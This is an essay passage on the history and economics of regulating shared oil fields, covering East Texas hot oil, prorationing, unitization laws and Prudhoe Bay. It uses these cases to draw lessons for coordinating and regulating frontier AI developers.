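The support of 90 percent was not enough, because the more oil the others left in the ground, the more a defiant firm could drain and the higher the price it could get. People called oil produced above a legal quota "hot oil". During 1932 courts suspended all 19 of the Railroad Commission's orders limiting output, and operators with shotguns turned inspectors away, according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission. Many inspectors took bribes to ignore violations. At the end of March 1933 the field was producing about a million barrels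 a day against a legal limit of 400,000. Saboteurs dynamited one pipeline three times that month. In May, when output peaked, the price fell to 4 cents a barrel.

### What Texas could not do alone

Producers pumped hot oil because they could sell it, and much of the market was outside Texas. The US Constitution gives Congress authority over trade between states. Railways accepted oil bound for other states without asking whether it was legal, and they won an injunction that kept Texas officials from interfering. A producer could even address a shipment to another state, then redirect it in transit to a buyer in Texas. Once a refiner had mixed hot oil with legal oil, nobody could tell them apart.

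The oil states also could not limit one another's output. In the spring of 1931 a committee of these states suggested a production allowance for each. By July, Texas was 273,000 barrels a day over its allowance and Oklahoma 82,000 over. A state that limited its output lost sales to states that did not, which was the problem of the two neighbouring leases on a larger scale.

In June 1933 Congress passed the National Industrial Recovery Act, a central law of President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. The act left each state to decide how much oil its producers could extract, and Section 9(c) let the president ban interstate shipment of oil extracted above that limit. Violators faced a fine of up to $1,000, six months in prison, or both. Roosevelt imposed the ban on 11 July. In August he approved a Petroleum Code, under which federal officials estimated how much oil the country needed and divided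 the total among the states.

The code briefly made it an offence to exceed a state quota. In September 1933 an executive order removed the paragraph that created the offence, but hardly anyone noticed for a long time. Oil companies challenged the deleted paragraph in court, government lawyers defended it, and a judge forbade its enforcement. Roosevelt restored the paragraph a year after its removal.

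Libecap and Wiggins treat these federal measures as the first effective control of East Texas without troops. The control was far from complete. In the autumn of 1934, Time's *Boiling Oil* put the flow of hot oil at 100,000 barrels a day or more, though 100,000 was less than a tenth of the field's peak daily output. It also reported that the state board responsible for production and the federal board responsible for shipments were only then meeting for the first time.

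On 7 January 1935 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down section 9(c) in *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*. The justices objected that Congress had left the decision to ban shipments of hot oil entirely to the president. The section set no policy, gave no standard for when to impose the ban, and did not require the president to establish any facts before making a shipment a crime. The justices did not decide whether Congress itself could ban such shipments.

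Congress took 46 days to fix that with a better statute, the Connally Hot Oil Act of 22 February 1935. The Act, now the U.S. Code chapter *Interstate Transportation of Petroleum Products*, defines oil produced above a state's limit as contraband and bans its shipment out of that state. The ban no longer depends on a presidential order. The president can suspend it, but only after finding that too little oil is moving between states to meet demand. Where officials think it necessary, they can also require every shipment from an area to have a certificate showing that the oil is legal.

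The Connally Act is named after Tom Connally, a Texas senator who had helped fight an earlier plan for federal control of oil. Texans had fiercely resisted that plan, and according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission, hostility to the interior secretary, Harold Ickes, united the industry behind the state regulator. Texans found the Connally Act easier to accept because Texas still set the limit and the federal government only helped enforce it.

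The last measure was the Interstate Oil Compact, which the U.S. Congress consented to on 27 August 1935. It could take effect once three of five named oil states had ratified it. The members agreed to pass laws against physical waste and to keep illegal oil out of commerce. According to Resources, the compact's commission could gather facts and make recommendations but could not give orders. A state that broke the terms owed the others nothing. The closing articles, which appear in Allred's *Legislative Messages of Hon. James V. Allred, Governor of Texas 1935-1939*, let any member leave on 60 days' notice and set the compact to expire in two years.

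Of these measures, the ban on shipments helped Texas most, because it reduced what a firm could gain by defying the Railroad Commission. The compact gave Texas some assurance that neighbouring states would limit their output, but no way to make them do so. The courts also became less of an obstacle. In *Railroad Commission of Texas v. Rowan & Nichols Oil Co* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an order that limited East Texas output and divided it among well owners.

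### How the race moved to drilling

Firms could still race while obeying the limit. The September 1931 order gave every well the same quota, so firms drilled more wells, as they had at Yates. Drilling had become an uncontrolled margin, a form of competition that a limit does not restrict.

When wells share a fixed output equally, every firm has a reason to drill, and small firms have slightly more. With 1,800 wells sharing 405,000 barrels a day, a firm with one well gets 225 barrels. If it drills a second, it gets almost 450, and the other firms lose what it gains. A firm that already owns a tenth of the wells gains only about 202 barrels from a new one, because the new well lowers the quotas of its existing wells. In practice, small firms drilled much more densely. By February 1933 the 24 largest firms had one well for every 14 acres, and the rest had one for every 9.

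Firms drilled an average of 110 wells a week for a year and a half. To limit total output, the Railroad Commission had to keep cutting the quota per well, which reached 37 barrels by December 1932. The last two rows of the table are simple arithmetic, and the repayment times exclude royalties and running costs.

| | September 1931 | December 1932 |
|---|---|---|
| Wells | about 1,800 | 9,300 |
| Quota for each well, barrels a day | 225 | 37 |
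| Legal output if every well filled its quota | 405,000 | 344,000 |
| Days to repay a $26,000 well at 85 cents a barrel | 136 | 827 |

In September 1931 a new well could pay for itself in under five months. By December 1932 a new well would have taken more than two years to do so. Firms had by then spent well over $100 million on wells, while the total output they were dividing had shrunk slightly.

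Texas law guaranteed 40 barrels a day to wells that needed pumping, because they cost more to run. When the ordinary quota fell to 37 barrels, owners of free-flowing wells began installing pumps, at $3,500 each, to qualify for the extra 3 barrels. At the prices of the time, the extra oil would have taken years to pay for a pump, so the owners presumably expected the ordinary quota to fall further.

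A congressional committee later reported that the rules had contributed to the drilling of 23,000 unnecessary wells in East Texas. Engineers told the committee that 3,000 wells would have drained the field. At $26,000 each, the unnecessary wells would have cost about $600 million. Libecap and Wiggins (1985), in *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, cite an industry estimate of over $200 million by 1937, but that covers fewer years of drilling. They found that dense drilling in the field continued for another 40 years.

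The quotas caused only part of this waste. Firms had drilled far too many wells at Hendrick before Texas set any quotas there, and they would surely have done the same in East Texas. But a quota based on acreage would have removed one of their reasons for drilling extra wells.

Regulators set quotas per well because small firms, which relied on draining oil from under their neighbors' land, would not accept quotas based on acreage. Libecap and Wiggins argue that regulators could not have gotten any limit without such concessions. That seems right for the Hendrick field, where half the quota depended on wells and the firms complied. But the concession did not secure agreement in East Texas, where small firms kept suing and cheating even though the quotas depended entirely on wells.

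### Whether the limits were worth their cost

This kind of limit, called prorationing, spread well beyond East Texas. Norvell describes the usual method, in which a state agency estimates the demand for the state's oil, then divides that amount among fields and finally among wells. The economist Morris Adelman estimated in 1964 that prorationing added $4 billion a year to the cost of producing oil. He and other critics wanted unitization instead.

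The best-known evidence in its favour comes from Erich Zimmermann, who in 1957 compared 20 fields in Arkansas, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Texas, ten discovered before formal regulation began and ten afterwards. Fifteen years after discovery, the older fields were producing on average 8.6 percent of their peak output, and the newer ones 73.9 percent. The five fields that Libecap and Wiggins studied, which produced oil both before and under regulation, averaged 28 percent.

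Zimmermann's percentages show that regulated fields declined much more slowly, but they don't measure how much more oil was recovered, because a limit also lowers the peak. Suppose an uncontrolled field opens at 100,000 barrels a day and yields 8,600 in its fifteenth year, or 8.6 percent of its peak. If regulators had held it to 11,600 barrels from the start and it still yielded 8,600 in year fifteen, the figure would be 74 percent, even though the field produced no more oil that year. The newer fields may also have had better engineers. Libecap and Wiggins say that slower withdrawal increased the total oil recovered, and the physics of reservoir pressure supports them.

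Zimmermann also passed on an industry estimate from the late 1940s that prorationing in four states prevented 100,000 unnecessary wells a year, worth $10 billion. Subtracting Adelman's $4 billion from this figure would not give the public's net gain. The two estimates cover different periods, and the larger one came from an industry that benefited from the limits. More importantly, the industry compared prorationing with an unrestrained race, whereas Adelman compared it with sensible production, which he argued would cost far less.

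The limits preserved oil and underground pressure that a race would have wasted, but they also left producers paying for thousands of wells that served only to claim a share of output. Libecap and Wiggins defend prorationing as a partial solution because a perfect rule would have conserved no oil if nobody agreed to it, though they still call the amount of waste extraordinary. The limits also supported the price of oil, so part of the producers' gain came from their customers.

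### Free margins and higher authority in AI

Anyone proposing a limit on AI should consider how companies could still compete under it. A cap on the computing power used to train a single model would be much like a quota per well. A company could train more models, look for more efficient training methods, or give finished models more computing time per task. A ban on releasing models above a certain level of ability would still let companies use those models internally, including for research on the next model.

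Competition over what a limit leaves unregulated could do more damage in AI than it did in East Texas. Extra wells wasted money, but they did not raise the field's legal output, because the Railroad Commission could cut every quota as the number of wells grew. Under a cap on computing power, AI developers could still race to find better training methods, which make models more capable and so could defeat the cap. The regulator would then have to keep lowering the cap or limit capability directly, which is harder to measure than barrels of oil.

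An AI regulator would also need support if companies defied it. Frontier AI has far fewer developers than East Texas had oil firms, so domestic enforcement might be easier, although Oklahoma sent troops even into fields with far fewer firms than East Texas. A US state that limited AI could still lose business and research to other states, just as Texas lost control of its oil once it crossed the state line. The state could ask Congress for help, but Congress would need to specify when limits apply, because a statute that let a president halt AI training at will would face the objection that defeated section 9(c).

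A national government has no higher authority to turn to. The oil states eventually faced the same problem with foreign oil. By 1968, according to Resources, the federal ban on hot oil mattered little, and the state limits depended much more on federal controls that kept out cheaper foreign oil. Import controls can protect a domestic limit on oil, but they would not stop a foreign developer from building a dangerous model. Governments would need an agreement with each other to do that, and it might well resemble the Interstate Oil Compact, which had a fact-finding body, no penalties and an easy exit. But the compact never had to work without the support of federal law, because the Connally Act was already in force when Congress approved the compact.

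## Why compulsory unitization laws spread unevenly

Unitization, the remedy that Adelman and other critics preferred to prorationing, removes the reason to drill extra wells. Yet owners seldom formed units voluntarily. In 1947 the economist Joe Bain counted no more than a dozen completely unitized oil pools among some 3,000 in the United States, and only 185 with even a partial unit. *Open-Access Losses and Delay in the Assignment of Property Rights* (Libecap, 2008) quotes a passage in which Bain says he found this hard to understand.

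Most oil states eventually passed compulsory unitization laws, which let a set majority of owners force the rest into a unit if a regulator approved. Texas never did, largely because the firms that refused to sign private deals also opposed the laws.

Owners who refused to unitize were giving up a lot of money. In the early 1940s the trade journal Oil Weekly estimated that early unitization of a field driven by dissolved gas would recover two to five times as much oil as an unrestrained race. A more modest 1957 estimate in the Oil and Gas Journal put recovery at 44 percent of the oil in place for fully unitized fields and 39 percent for partly unitized ones. On a small reservoir of 100 million barrels, the extra 5 million barrels were worth over $15 million. Libecap and Wiggins cite both estimates in their 1985 article, in which they try to explain why owners still refused.

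The owners of Slaughter, a 71,000-acre field in West Texas, could not agree on one unit and instead formed 28, the smallest covering 80 acres. Late in a field's life, operators inject water to push the remaining oil towards their wells, but the water can also push oil across a unit's boundary. To prevent that, the Slaughter operators drilled 427 injection wells along the edges of their units. These wells cost about $360,000 each, or $156 million in total, and a single operator would have needed none of them.

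### Why owners could not settle the shares

Owners had to set their shares permanently. Before a merger, anyone can measure how much oil each lease produces. Afterwards, the operator plugs some wells, turns others into injection wells and changes how oil moves underground, so nobody can work out which lease a barrel came from or what a lease would have yielded on its own. Libecap and Wiggins studied units in Oklahoma, Texas and Wyoming from 1948 to 1975 and found that owners did not revise the shares once a unit was running.

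The owners therefore had to value every lease in advance, using evidence that was easy to dispute. Engineers can examine only the rock right around each well and have to guess at what lies between wells. At the Prentice field in West Texas, estimates of porosity, the fraction of the rock made up of pores that can hold oil, differed by 60 to 100 percent. Disagreements like this helped delay a unit there for nine years.

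An invented example shows how a gap of that size affects the shares. Two leases cover equal volumes of rock, and both owners accept that B's rock has a porosity of 10 percent. A's engineers estimate the porosity of A's rock at 12 percent, while B's engineers estimate it at 7.5 percent. If porosity decides the shares, A claims 12/22 of the field, or 55 percent, and B offers A 7.5/17.5, or 43 percent. On a field with 100 million recoverable barrels, the two positions differ by nearly 12 million barrels.

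Each firm also knew its own lease best, because it had records of how hard it had pumped and what its engineers made of the results. Rivals had good reason to distrust what it told them. In *Imperfect Information, Multilateral Bargaining, and Unitization*, Wiggins, Hackett and Battalio (1991) ran an experiment that imitated unit negotiations. They concluded that imperfect information influences which sharing rule people choose and undermines their agreements, which fitted earlier bargaining experiments by the economist Alvin Roth and colleagues. The experiment helps separate the effect of information from other differences, since real firms that know different things usually also differ in size and geology. But people in a laboratory don't have an oil field at stake, so Prentice is better evidence of how long such a dispute can last.

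### Why holding out paid

Owners who privately knew that their leases were worse than the public estimates had a strong incentive to sign a unitization agreement at once, while those who knew their leases were better could refuse, expecting later production to justify a larger share. The richest and longest-lived leases were the hardest to value, so their owners were the most likely to stay out.

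Delay damaged the whole field, but a small firm bore little of the damage. Suppose a field is worth $100 million if everyone unitizes now and $90 million if they wait. A firm with 2 percent gets $2 million by joining now. If holding out raises its share to 2.5 percent, it gets $2.25 million, so it gains $250,000 while the field loses $10 million. A firm with 40 percent might also gain half a percentage point by holding out over one underrated lease, but it would end up with about $36.5 million instead of $40 million. For either firm, waiting pays only if its share grows by more than a ninth. A firm with a single good lease can more easily hope for such an increase than a firm with many leases of varying quality.

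The other owners could not easily pay the holdout to join, because if they paid for favourable secret information, every firm would claim to have some. Small firms also wanted to keep their legal privileges. Regulators let them drill more densely than their neighbours, so per-well quotas let them produce more per acre. They would lose that advantage in a unit that shared revenue by acreage.

Pride was also an obstacle. MacDonald notes in *Land Tenure Patterns and Unitization Legislation* that an oil company has to operate some wells for the industry to take it seriously. At Prudhoe Bay in Alaska, North America's largest oil field, neither Atlantic Richfield nor British Petroleum would let the other have the prestige of running it, so each ran a part.

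As a field aged, its production record brought the estimates closer together, and less oil was left to argue about. Private units therefore tended to form late, after much of the waste they could have prevented had already occurred.

### Three legal regimes

Libecap and Wiggins compared oil output under three sets of rules. On federal land, which makes up much of Wyoming, firms usually formed a unit before finding any oil. The Mineral Leasing Act of 1920 limited how much land one firm could lease in a state, but leases in a unit were exempt from the limit and lasted as long as the unit did. Once someone had identified a promising formation, the firms usually unitized the land above it within six months, by majority rule. They shared costs and returns by acreage because they had no better basis for dividing them.

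When drilling found oil, the federal Bureau of Land Management drew a boundary around the proven land. Only leases inside the boundary shared the revenue, still by acreage, and the bureau moved the boundary as firms learned more. A firm that thought the operator was neglecting its land could drill there itself. If it found enough oil, it could demand to be included and recover several times its drilling costs. The firms had therefore agreed early on how to divide the revenue, without guaranteeing that any particular firm would receive some.

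In Oklahoma, operators with 63 percent of the acreage could force the rest into a unit, but only after they had developed the field. Texas also restricted units to developed land, and it required every owner's consent. The table shows the percentage of each state's oil that came from units covering a whole field.

| Year | Wyoming | Oklahoma | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 58 | 9 | 0 |
| 1955 | 55 | 25 | 4 |
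| 1965 | 70 | 30 | 16 |
| 1975 | 82 | 38 | 20 |

The Texas column leaves out partial units, which were common because the Railroad Commission would approve a unit that excluded owners who refused to join. In 1971 the 15 largest partial units produced 26 percent of the state's oil, more than all the fieldwide units together. Texas owners therefore cooperated more than the table shows, though in the fragmented way that was so expensive at Slaughter. In Oklahoma, majorities did use their power to compel owners to join. In a random sample of 261 fields there, Libecap and Wiggins found that 134 had less than unanimous approval.

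Old fields are easier to unitize than new ones, and small fields are easier than large ones, so the three states might have differed even under identical laws. To allow for this, Libecap and Wiggins ran a regression, a statistical method for separating several influences, on the annual figures from 1948 to 1975. They estimated

*Y* = *a* + *b*·*SIZE* + *d*·*DEP*,

where *Y* is the percentage of a state's oil that came from fieldwide units, *SIZE* is average output per field, and *DEP* is the percentage of the state's known oil that producers had already extracted. Texas was the baseline, and *a*, *b* and *d* could each take different values in Wyoming and Oklahoma. In Texas, each extra percentage point of depletion went with 0.64 points more unitized output. In Oklahoma the figure was 1.55, perhaps because a unit could go ahead there once most of the leases, rather than all of them, were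 running low.

They estimated that, at average values for the period, federal policy raised the unitized share by 58 percentage points compared with Texas, and Oklahoma's law raised it by 37. For 1975 alone, their estimates were 59 and 14 points.

Adjusting for size and depletion made little difference to the Wyoming estimate, which almost exactly matches the average unadjusted gap between the two states. The 37-point estimate for Oklahoma is hard to believe, because fieldwide units produced about 26 percent of the state's oil in an average year, and subtracting 37 points from that gives a negative share. The 1975 estimate of 14 points is more plausible, because the unadjusted gap that year was 18 points.

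A bigger problem is that all 84 observations come from three jurisdictions whose rules hardly changed. Anything else that set Wyoming apart throughout the period would look like an effect of federal policy. Federal leases were much larger, for example, and the government earned royalties on the oil, so it had its own reason to promote units.

Better evidence about timing comes from within Wyoming. On old federal fields that firms had developed before unitizing, negotiations dragged on and often broke down, as they did in Texas, although the firms could have had the same exemption from the land limit. Drillers found Salt Creek, the state's largest field, in 1917, but its owners unitized it only in 1939, nine years after Congress began to encourage units. Salt Creek had the same landlord and law as the newer fields, but its firms already knew what their leases were worth.

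### How small firms shaped the laws

Congress added the unit provisions in 1930, when a race on the Kettleman Hills field in California was reducing the government's royalties. Libecap and Wiggins found no record of political opposition. Federal land produced only 3 percent of American oil in 1936, mostly from large leases, so few small firms had anything to lose.

Oklahoma had many more small firms, and bills for compulsory unitization failed there in 1941 and 1943. But the state had already removed some of the privileges that small firms elsewhere were defending. It set minimum distances between wells in 1935, and in 1941 it began making owners of small plots combine them for drilling. The law passed in 1945 still contained large concessions. It required consent covering 85 percent of the leases and exempted fields discovered more than 20 years earlier. It also allowed units only on fully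 developed reservoirs, which ruled out the early units that would have saved the most.

Regulators soon used the law to unitize two major fields. Opponents failed to repeal it in 1947 and then lost a challenge in the state supreme court. By 1951 one of the two units, West Cement Medrano, was producing 70,000 barrels a day more than it would have without a merger, and the extra oil was worth $180,000 a day. Its operator had closed the wells that wasted gas and was pumping gas back underground instead of selling it. That year the legislature cut the threshold from 85 to 63 percent with little controversy. Visible results may have weakened the opposition, although small firms also had fewer privileges left to defend.

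In Texas, small firms were more numerous and had more to protect. By 1948 the state had some 3,400 small producers, many of them on the East Texas field. Their organisation, the Texas Independent Producers and Royalty Owners Association (TIPRO), fought laws that would combine small plots and helped block quotas based on acreage. In 1947 it helped defeat a bill that would have allowed voluntary units, which were then effectively illegal under state antitrust law. A similar bill passed in 1949, but only after legislators strengthened its requirement for unanimous consent. Over the next 26 years, every bill for compulsory unitization failed.

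The per-well quotas in East Texas therefore cost money and also made a better remedy harder to adopt, because the firms that came to depend on the quotas opposed it. Libecap observes more generally that inefficient rules create groups that support them.

Another explanation, from MacDonald, is that Oklahoma needed the law more. Settlers received much of Oklahoma in plots of 160 acres, while Texas often sold or granted land in far larger blocks. Using records from 1999, MacDonald found an average of 37 operators on Oklahoma's large fields and 19 on those in Texas. In a random sample, one operator held every lease on 65 percent of Texas fields but on only 18 percent of Oklahoma's. These counts date from half a century after the legislatures made their choices, though, and more owners can also mean more opponents. Greater need may have helped the law pass in Oklahoma, but it doesn't explain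 why Texas legislators rejected even voluntary units in 1947.

### The law in 2026

According to Libecap, all the other oil states adopted some form of compulsory unitization between the late 1940s and the 1960s. The *IOGCC Model Statute and Fieldwide Unitization References*, from June 2000, lists the rules of the 30 member states of the Interstate Oil and Gas Compact Commission, which grew out of the 1935 oil compact. Only Texas and Maryland had no compulsory law, and Texas was the only major producer without one.

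| Owners' consent required in June 2000 | Examples |
|---|---|
| None | Alaska, Pennsylvania |
| 60 to 67 percent | New York (60), Oklahoma (63), Alabama (66⅔) |
| 70 to 75 percent | North Dakota (70), Louisiana (75), New Mexico (75) |
| 80 percent | Colorado, Montana, Wyoming |
| No compulsory law | Texas, Maryland |

A high approval threshold can block a unit that hardly anyone opposes, because many royalty owners are hard to find. Reaching the threshold also doesn't settle each owner's share. If owners can't agree on a formula, the regulator has to choose one. *Significant Cases in Oil and Gas Law* (Rogers 2011) describes three cases in which state courts upheld the regulator's choice. In one, a 1982 Wyoming case, the formula had eleven factors and had barely won the required 75 percent, but the judges accepted it because further delay would have wasted oil.

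Texas still relies on voluntary unit agreements. Under its *Natural Resources Code*, as of September 2025, "no person shall be compelled or required to enter into such an agreement." The agreements it authorises can cover only the developed part of a field.

Supporters have kept trying to pass a compulsory unitization law in Texas. *S.B. No. 1821* failed in 1999, and both *H.B. No. 100* (2013) and *S.B. No. 177* (2017) died in committee. The 2017 bill would have bound everyone once the owners of 70 percent of the working interests (those who pay for the operation) agreed, along with the owners of 70 percent of the royalty interests for which ballots were returned. It left exploration and early production alone, much as Oklahoma's law had. Small producers are still organised. TIPRO's *2025 End-of-Session Legislative Analysis Report* (2025) puts the group's membership at nearly 3,000, which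 now includes the largest publicly traded independents.

Owners in Texas have unitized many fields anyway, as Weaver (1986) showed, partly because the Railroad Commission issued orders to push them into agreeing. By MacDonald's count, 46 percent of large Texas fields had a unit in 1999, compared with 91 percent in Oklahoma.

Texas does compel some owners to combine their land for a single well, which is called pooling. A 1965 law lets the owner of a small or irregular plot force their way into a neighbour's drilling unit. Fraser (2026), in *"Muscling-In" the Shale Era*, argues that the courts have left this law with little use. In 2024 the Texas Supreme Court refused to let a company with a lease on a state-owned riverbed join the units next door, because the wells in those units were not draining the company's oil. Most new drilling in Texas is in shale, which is so tight that properly spaced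 wells hardly drain the land next door. The old dispute therefore matters less for new wells, since neighbours race only when they share a pool.

### Whether refusing can be reasonable

Some firms may have had good reasons to refuse unitization. In *Regulatory Remedies to the Common Pool*, Smith and Libecap (2001) consider fields that contain both oil and gas. If one firm's lease lies mainly over gas and another's over oil, the first may want to sell the gas now while the second wants it kept underground to maintain pressure. To form a unit, they have to agree how much gas is worth a barrel of oil. Smith and Libecap argue that for every possible unit in such a field, there may be some arrangement without a unit that is better for at least one owner and worse for none. Compulsion would then be bound to harm somebody. This result is theoretical, and it matters much less where owners all have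 the same kind of asset and disagree only about how much each has.

Mohan and Goorha (2011), in *Competition and Unitization in Oil Extraction*, object more broadly that a unit will not always do better than competition, which would explain why firms hesitate to join. Unit contracts cannot cover everything that might happen, so a unit can suffer from the tragedy of the anticommons, in which so many people can block the use of a resource that too little of it gets used. But a 63 percent rule removes most of these vetoes, so the problem is also an argument against requiring unanimity.

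### Whether AI developers still stand behind a veil

Federal units succeeded because firms accepted a sharing rule before anyone knew which leases were rich. Libecap and Wiggins call this negotiating behind a veil of ignorance, the philosopher John Rawls's term for choosing rules without knowing your own position. Libecap adds that uncertainty need not prevent agreement if everyone shares it equally. Agreement becomes harder when some parties know more than others.

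AI developers already know roughly how their current models rank, and each knows more about its own unreleased work than its rivals do. An agreement that froze today's ranking would suit the leader, but a company that privately expected to move up would refuse to sign, like the owner of an undervalued oil lease.

Nobody can be sure which company will first build a system that does AI research without human help. Developers could agree now that whoever gets there first must stop and let inspectors in. Like a federal exploratory unit, this agreement would set a rule before anyone knows for certain whom it will affect. But the uncertainty is already limited, since a company with more computing power can expect to get there sooner, and it will shrink as the companies learn who is ahead.

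Oil firms on federal land were also exempted from the limit on leased land if they joined. The US government does not own the AI industry's resources as it owned that land, but it can offer the antitrust exemption that AI companies asked for in 2026. Congress could reward early agreement by giving the exemption only to companies that accepted a rule like this in advance. It would lose a good incentive if it granted the exemption without conditions.

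Judging by the oil cases, the most likely holdout is a smaller developer that believes its own research is better than outsiders think. Large developers have more to lose from a disaster that discredits the whole industry, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all supported pacing, at least in general terms. They may also have wanted to protect their lead. A holdout could do more damage in AI than in oil. At Slaughter, operators could protect their oil from neighbouring units by paying for wells along the boundary. AI developers that paused could guard their models against theft and support limits on chip sales, but neither measure would stop a capable rival from making progress on its own.

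A law could let a majority of developers bind the rest. With so few developers, a small change in the threshold could decide who controls the outcome. By the July 2026 staff counts, OpenAI has 40 percent of the three leading companies' combined staff, Google 39 percent and Anthropic 21 percent. If votes followed those shares, each company would have a veto under Oklahoma's original 85 percent rule. At 63 percent, OpenAI and Google could bind Anthropic, but Anthropic and either one of them would fall just short. At New York's 60 percent, any two could bind the third. Voting by computing power or revenue would raise the same problem. Each company would lobby for the threshold that favoured it.

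It is less clear whether holdouts could also block a law. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Contracting and the Commons* concludes that the obstacles to private coordination generally prevent the best regulation too. In Texas, however, small producers were strong because there were many of them, and they beat large oil companies that wanted the law. A single AI developer would need allies, such as investors, chip makers and businesses that build on its models. It could also argue that any limit would give China the lead. Its chances would depend on how many people by then earned their living from unrestricted development.

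Opponents of regulation sometimes change sides. American chemical companies resisted controls on chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, until they had developed substitutes. Libecap reports that they then lobbied for international restrictions. An AI company that could meet a safety standard more cheaply than its rivals might also come to support it.

Lawmakers can also create opponents by accident, as Texas did with its per-well quotas. If an AI law exempted small developers to win their support, some companies would build their business on the exemption and fight any attempt to end it. Oklahoma first removed many of its small firms' privileges, then passed a weak unitization law and strengthened it six years later. Congress could similarly begin by exempting existing AI models and covering only more capable ones, but it might not have six years to strengthen the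 law if it proved too weak.

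## One operator for a shared field, and one project for frontier AI

Once the owners of an oil field form a unit, they have little reason to race, because each receives a set percentage of the field's oil whichever well it comes from, and nobody gains by draining a neighbour's lease. How well this works depends on a few clauses in the contract. Merging the leading AI developers into one project would require similar clauses, which several people have tried to draft.

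### What the owners sign

Two contracts usually create a unit. The first is between the oil companies and the owners of the land or the royalties. The second, the Unit Operating Agreement, is among the companies and sets out how they will run the field together. Justia's *Trading Bay Unit Operating Agreement (Cook Inlet, Alaska)*, for example, covers the operator's duties, voting, disputes, and the division of costs and oil.

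The companies choose one of themselves as operator, usually the firm with the biggest share, since it would lose most from bad management. The contract holds the operator only to its "best efforts", because a field may produce for another 20 years and nobody can write detailed instructions that far ahead. A committee of the other owners supervises the operator, with votes in proportion to their shares. Major decisions need larger majorities, and the contract has a procedure for removing the operator.

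In most units, the companies produce the oil jointly but each sells its own share, because joint sales could bring antitrust trouble. AI developers could in principle do the same by building one model together and selling competing products based on it.

If a test well shows that the reservoir extends further than anyone thought, the unit expands to include the new land. If a newcomer receives 10 percent, a 40 percent share falls to 36 and a 20 percent share falls to 18. The existing owners' shares stay in the same proportion to one another, so they don't have to reopen their bargain.

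### Why costs and revenue have to match

Suppose an owner has a share *s* of the unit's revenue and a share *k* of its costs. The owner gains *sR* − *kC* from a project that costs *C* and brings in *R*. If the two shares are equal, the gain is *s*(*R* − *C*), which is positive exactly when the whole field gains. An owner who votes in their own interest then also votes for what is best for the field.

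That stops being true when a firm's share of revenue differs from its share of costs. The table compares two firms that each receive 30 percent of revenue, one paying 30 percent of costs and the other 10 percent. The last column shows the second firm's partners, who receive the other 70 percent of revenue and pay 90 percent of costs. Each plant costs $100 million, and the figures are gains or losses in millions of dollars.

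| | Whole field | Firm with 30 and 30 | Firm with 30 and 10 | Its partners, with 70 and 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant that brings in $80 million | −20 | −6 | +14 | −34 |
| Plant that brings in $120 million | +20 | +6 | +26 | −6 |

The firm whose share of revenue equals its share of costs opposes the bad plant and supports the good one. The firm with 30 percent of the revenue and 10 percent of the costs supports both, because it gains from any project that returns more than a third of its cost. Its partners reject both, because they gain only if a project returns more than about 1.3 times its cost. The same mismatch therefore makes some owners want too much investment and others too little.

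The owners could settle a particular dispute with a side payment, but they would have to bargain again the next time oil prices or the reservoir changed.

### Sixty agreements

Libecap and Smith checked whether real contracts follow this rule. They collected 60 operating agreements from the United States and Canada, dating from 1934 to 1992. The units had between 2 and 113 owners who paid the costs.

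| How the owners divided the field | Agreements | Agreements with matched shares |
|---|---|---|
| One set of shares throughout | 27 | 27 |
| Different shares before and after injection begins | 19 | 19, within each phase |
| Separate shares in oil and in gas | 11 | 1 |
| Both kinds of division | 3 | 0 |

The 19 agreements in the second row could give some owners a reason to delay the second phase, when the operator starts injecting water or gas, because a lease that produces well at first may matter less after that. To prevent this, the owners agreed in advance on a trigger for the second phase, such as a given total output or ratio of gas to oil. All but one of the 19 contracts had a trigger, and the exception may just be missing an attachment that contained one. A trigger also discourages owners who expect to do better in the second phase from pumping less in the first, because pumping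 less postpones the trigger.

Contracts that give owners separate shares in oil and gas have no such remedy, because the two sides want different things at the same time. Owners accepted these contracts when they could not agree on how much gas was worth relative to oil.

The sample clearly shows what owners write when they can agree, but it is weaker evidence that matched shares prevent conflict, because owners settle most disputes privately. The regulators' files in Texas and Oklahoma contained little sign of long disputes within the units studied. Only one of the 60 units left a long public record of fighting, and that unit had separate shares in oil and gas.

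### Prudhoe Bay

Drillers found Prudhoe Bay, on Alaska's north coast, in 1968. BP's leases covered much of the oil rim, the zone that held most of the oil. Exxon and Atlantic Richfield (ARCO) had most of the gas cap above it. No pipeline could carry the gas to market, so nobody knew whether the companies would sell it or keep it underground to push out oil. After eight years of bargaining, they gave up on finding a common price, and in 1977 they signed an agreement with separate sets of shares for the oil rim and the gas cap.

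| Owner | Oil rim, percent | Gas cap, percent | Whole field after the 2000 settlement, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP | 51 | 14 | 26.7 |
| Exxon, later ExxonMobil | 22 | 42 | 36.8 |
| ARCO, whose share Phillips bought | 22 | 42 | 36.5 |
| Small owners | 5 | 2 | Left for later agreement |

John Reeder, who helped write the agreement, told Petroleum News that dividing the field into separate areas worked well in its early years. In a 1997 report to Alaska's oil regulator, Smith dated the breakdown of this arrangement to the mid-1980s. He argued that the owners had balanced their interests through a series of fixed trades, which could not withstand changes in prices, costs and the reservoir itself. *Early trades created two participating areas at Prudhoe* (Nelson, 2000) summarises his report.

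The worst dispute was over the gas that came up with the oil. The companies could extract liquids from it, blend them into the crude and ship them down the Trans-Alaska Pipeline to be sold. Or they could use it to make a fluid and pump that back underground to free more oil. BP, which owned half the oil rim, wanted to inject the fluid, while ARCO and Exxon, which owned most of the gas, wanted to sell the liquids.

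In February 1995 ARCO began blending more liquids into the oil from its side of the field. BP cut its own blending by the same amount, so total shipments didn't change. ARCO then raised its blending again, and BP made another matching cut. BP also went to court to take its oil separately, and asked for permission to build a new pipeline across the field, which had no need for one, to keep its oil away from ARCO's liquids.

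The total loss from the conflict is hard to estimate. BP estimated that injecting as much as possible would recover another 150 to 200 million barrels, and that ARCO's plan would lose 60 to 80 million barrels of oil and gas liquids. But BP was a party to the dispute, and the regulator disagreed, deciding in 1995 that selling the liquids would give the greatest total recovery (Nelson, *BP says owners worked issue of more MI*, 2014). The clearer losses came from delay and duplication. Libecap and Smith blame the start of the field's decline in 1988 on the owners' failure to agree who would pay for equipment to handle the growing volume of gas. When BP later took over the whole field, it aimed to save $100 million a year and had got about halfway by August 2001 (Oil & Gas Journal, *Alaska Update*, 2001). That was on top of savings from the early 1990s, when the two operators had begun to share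 drilling, warehouses and transport.

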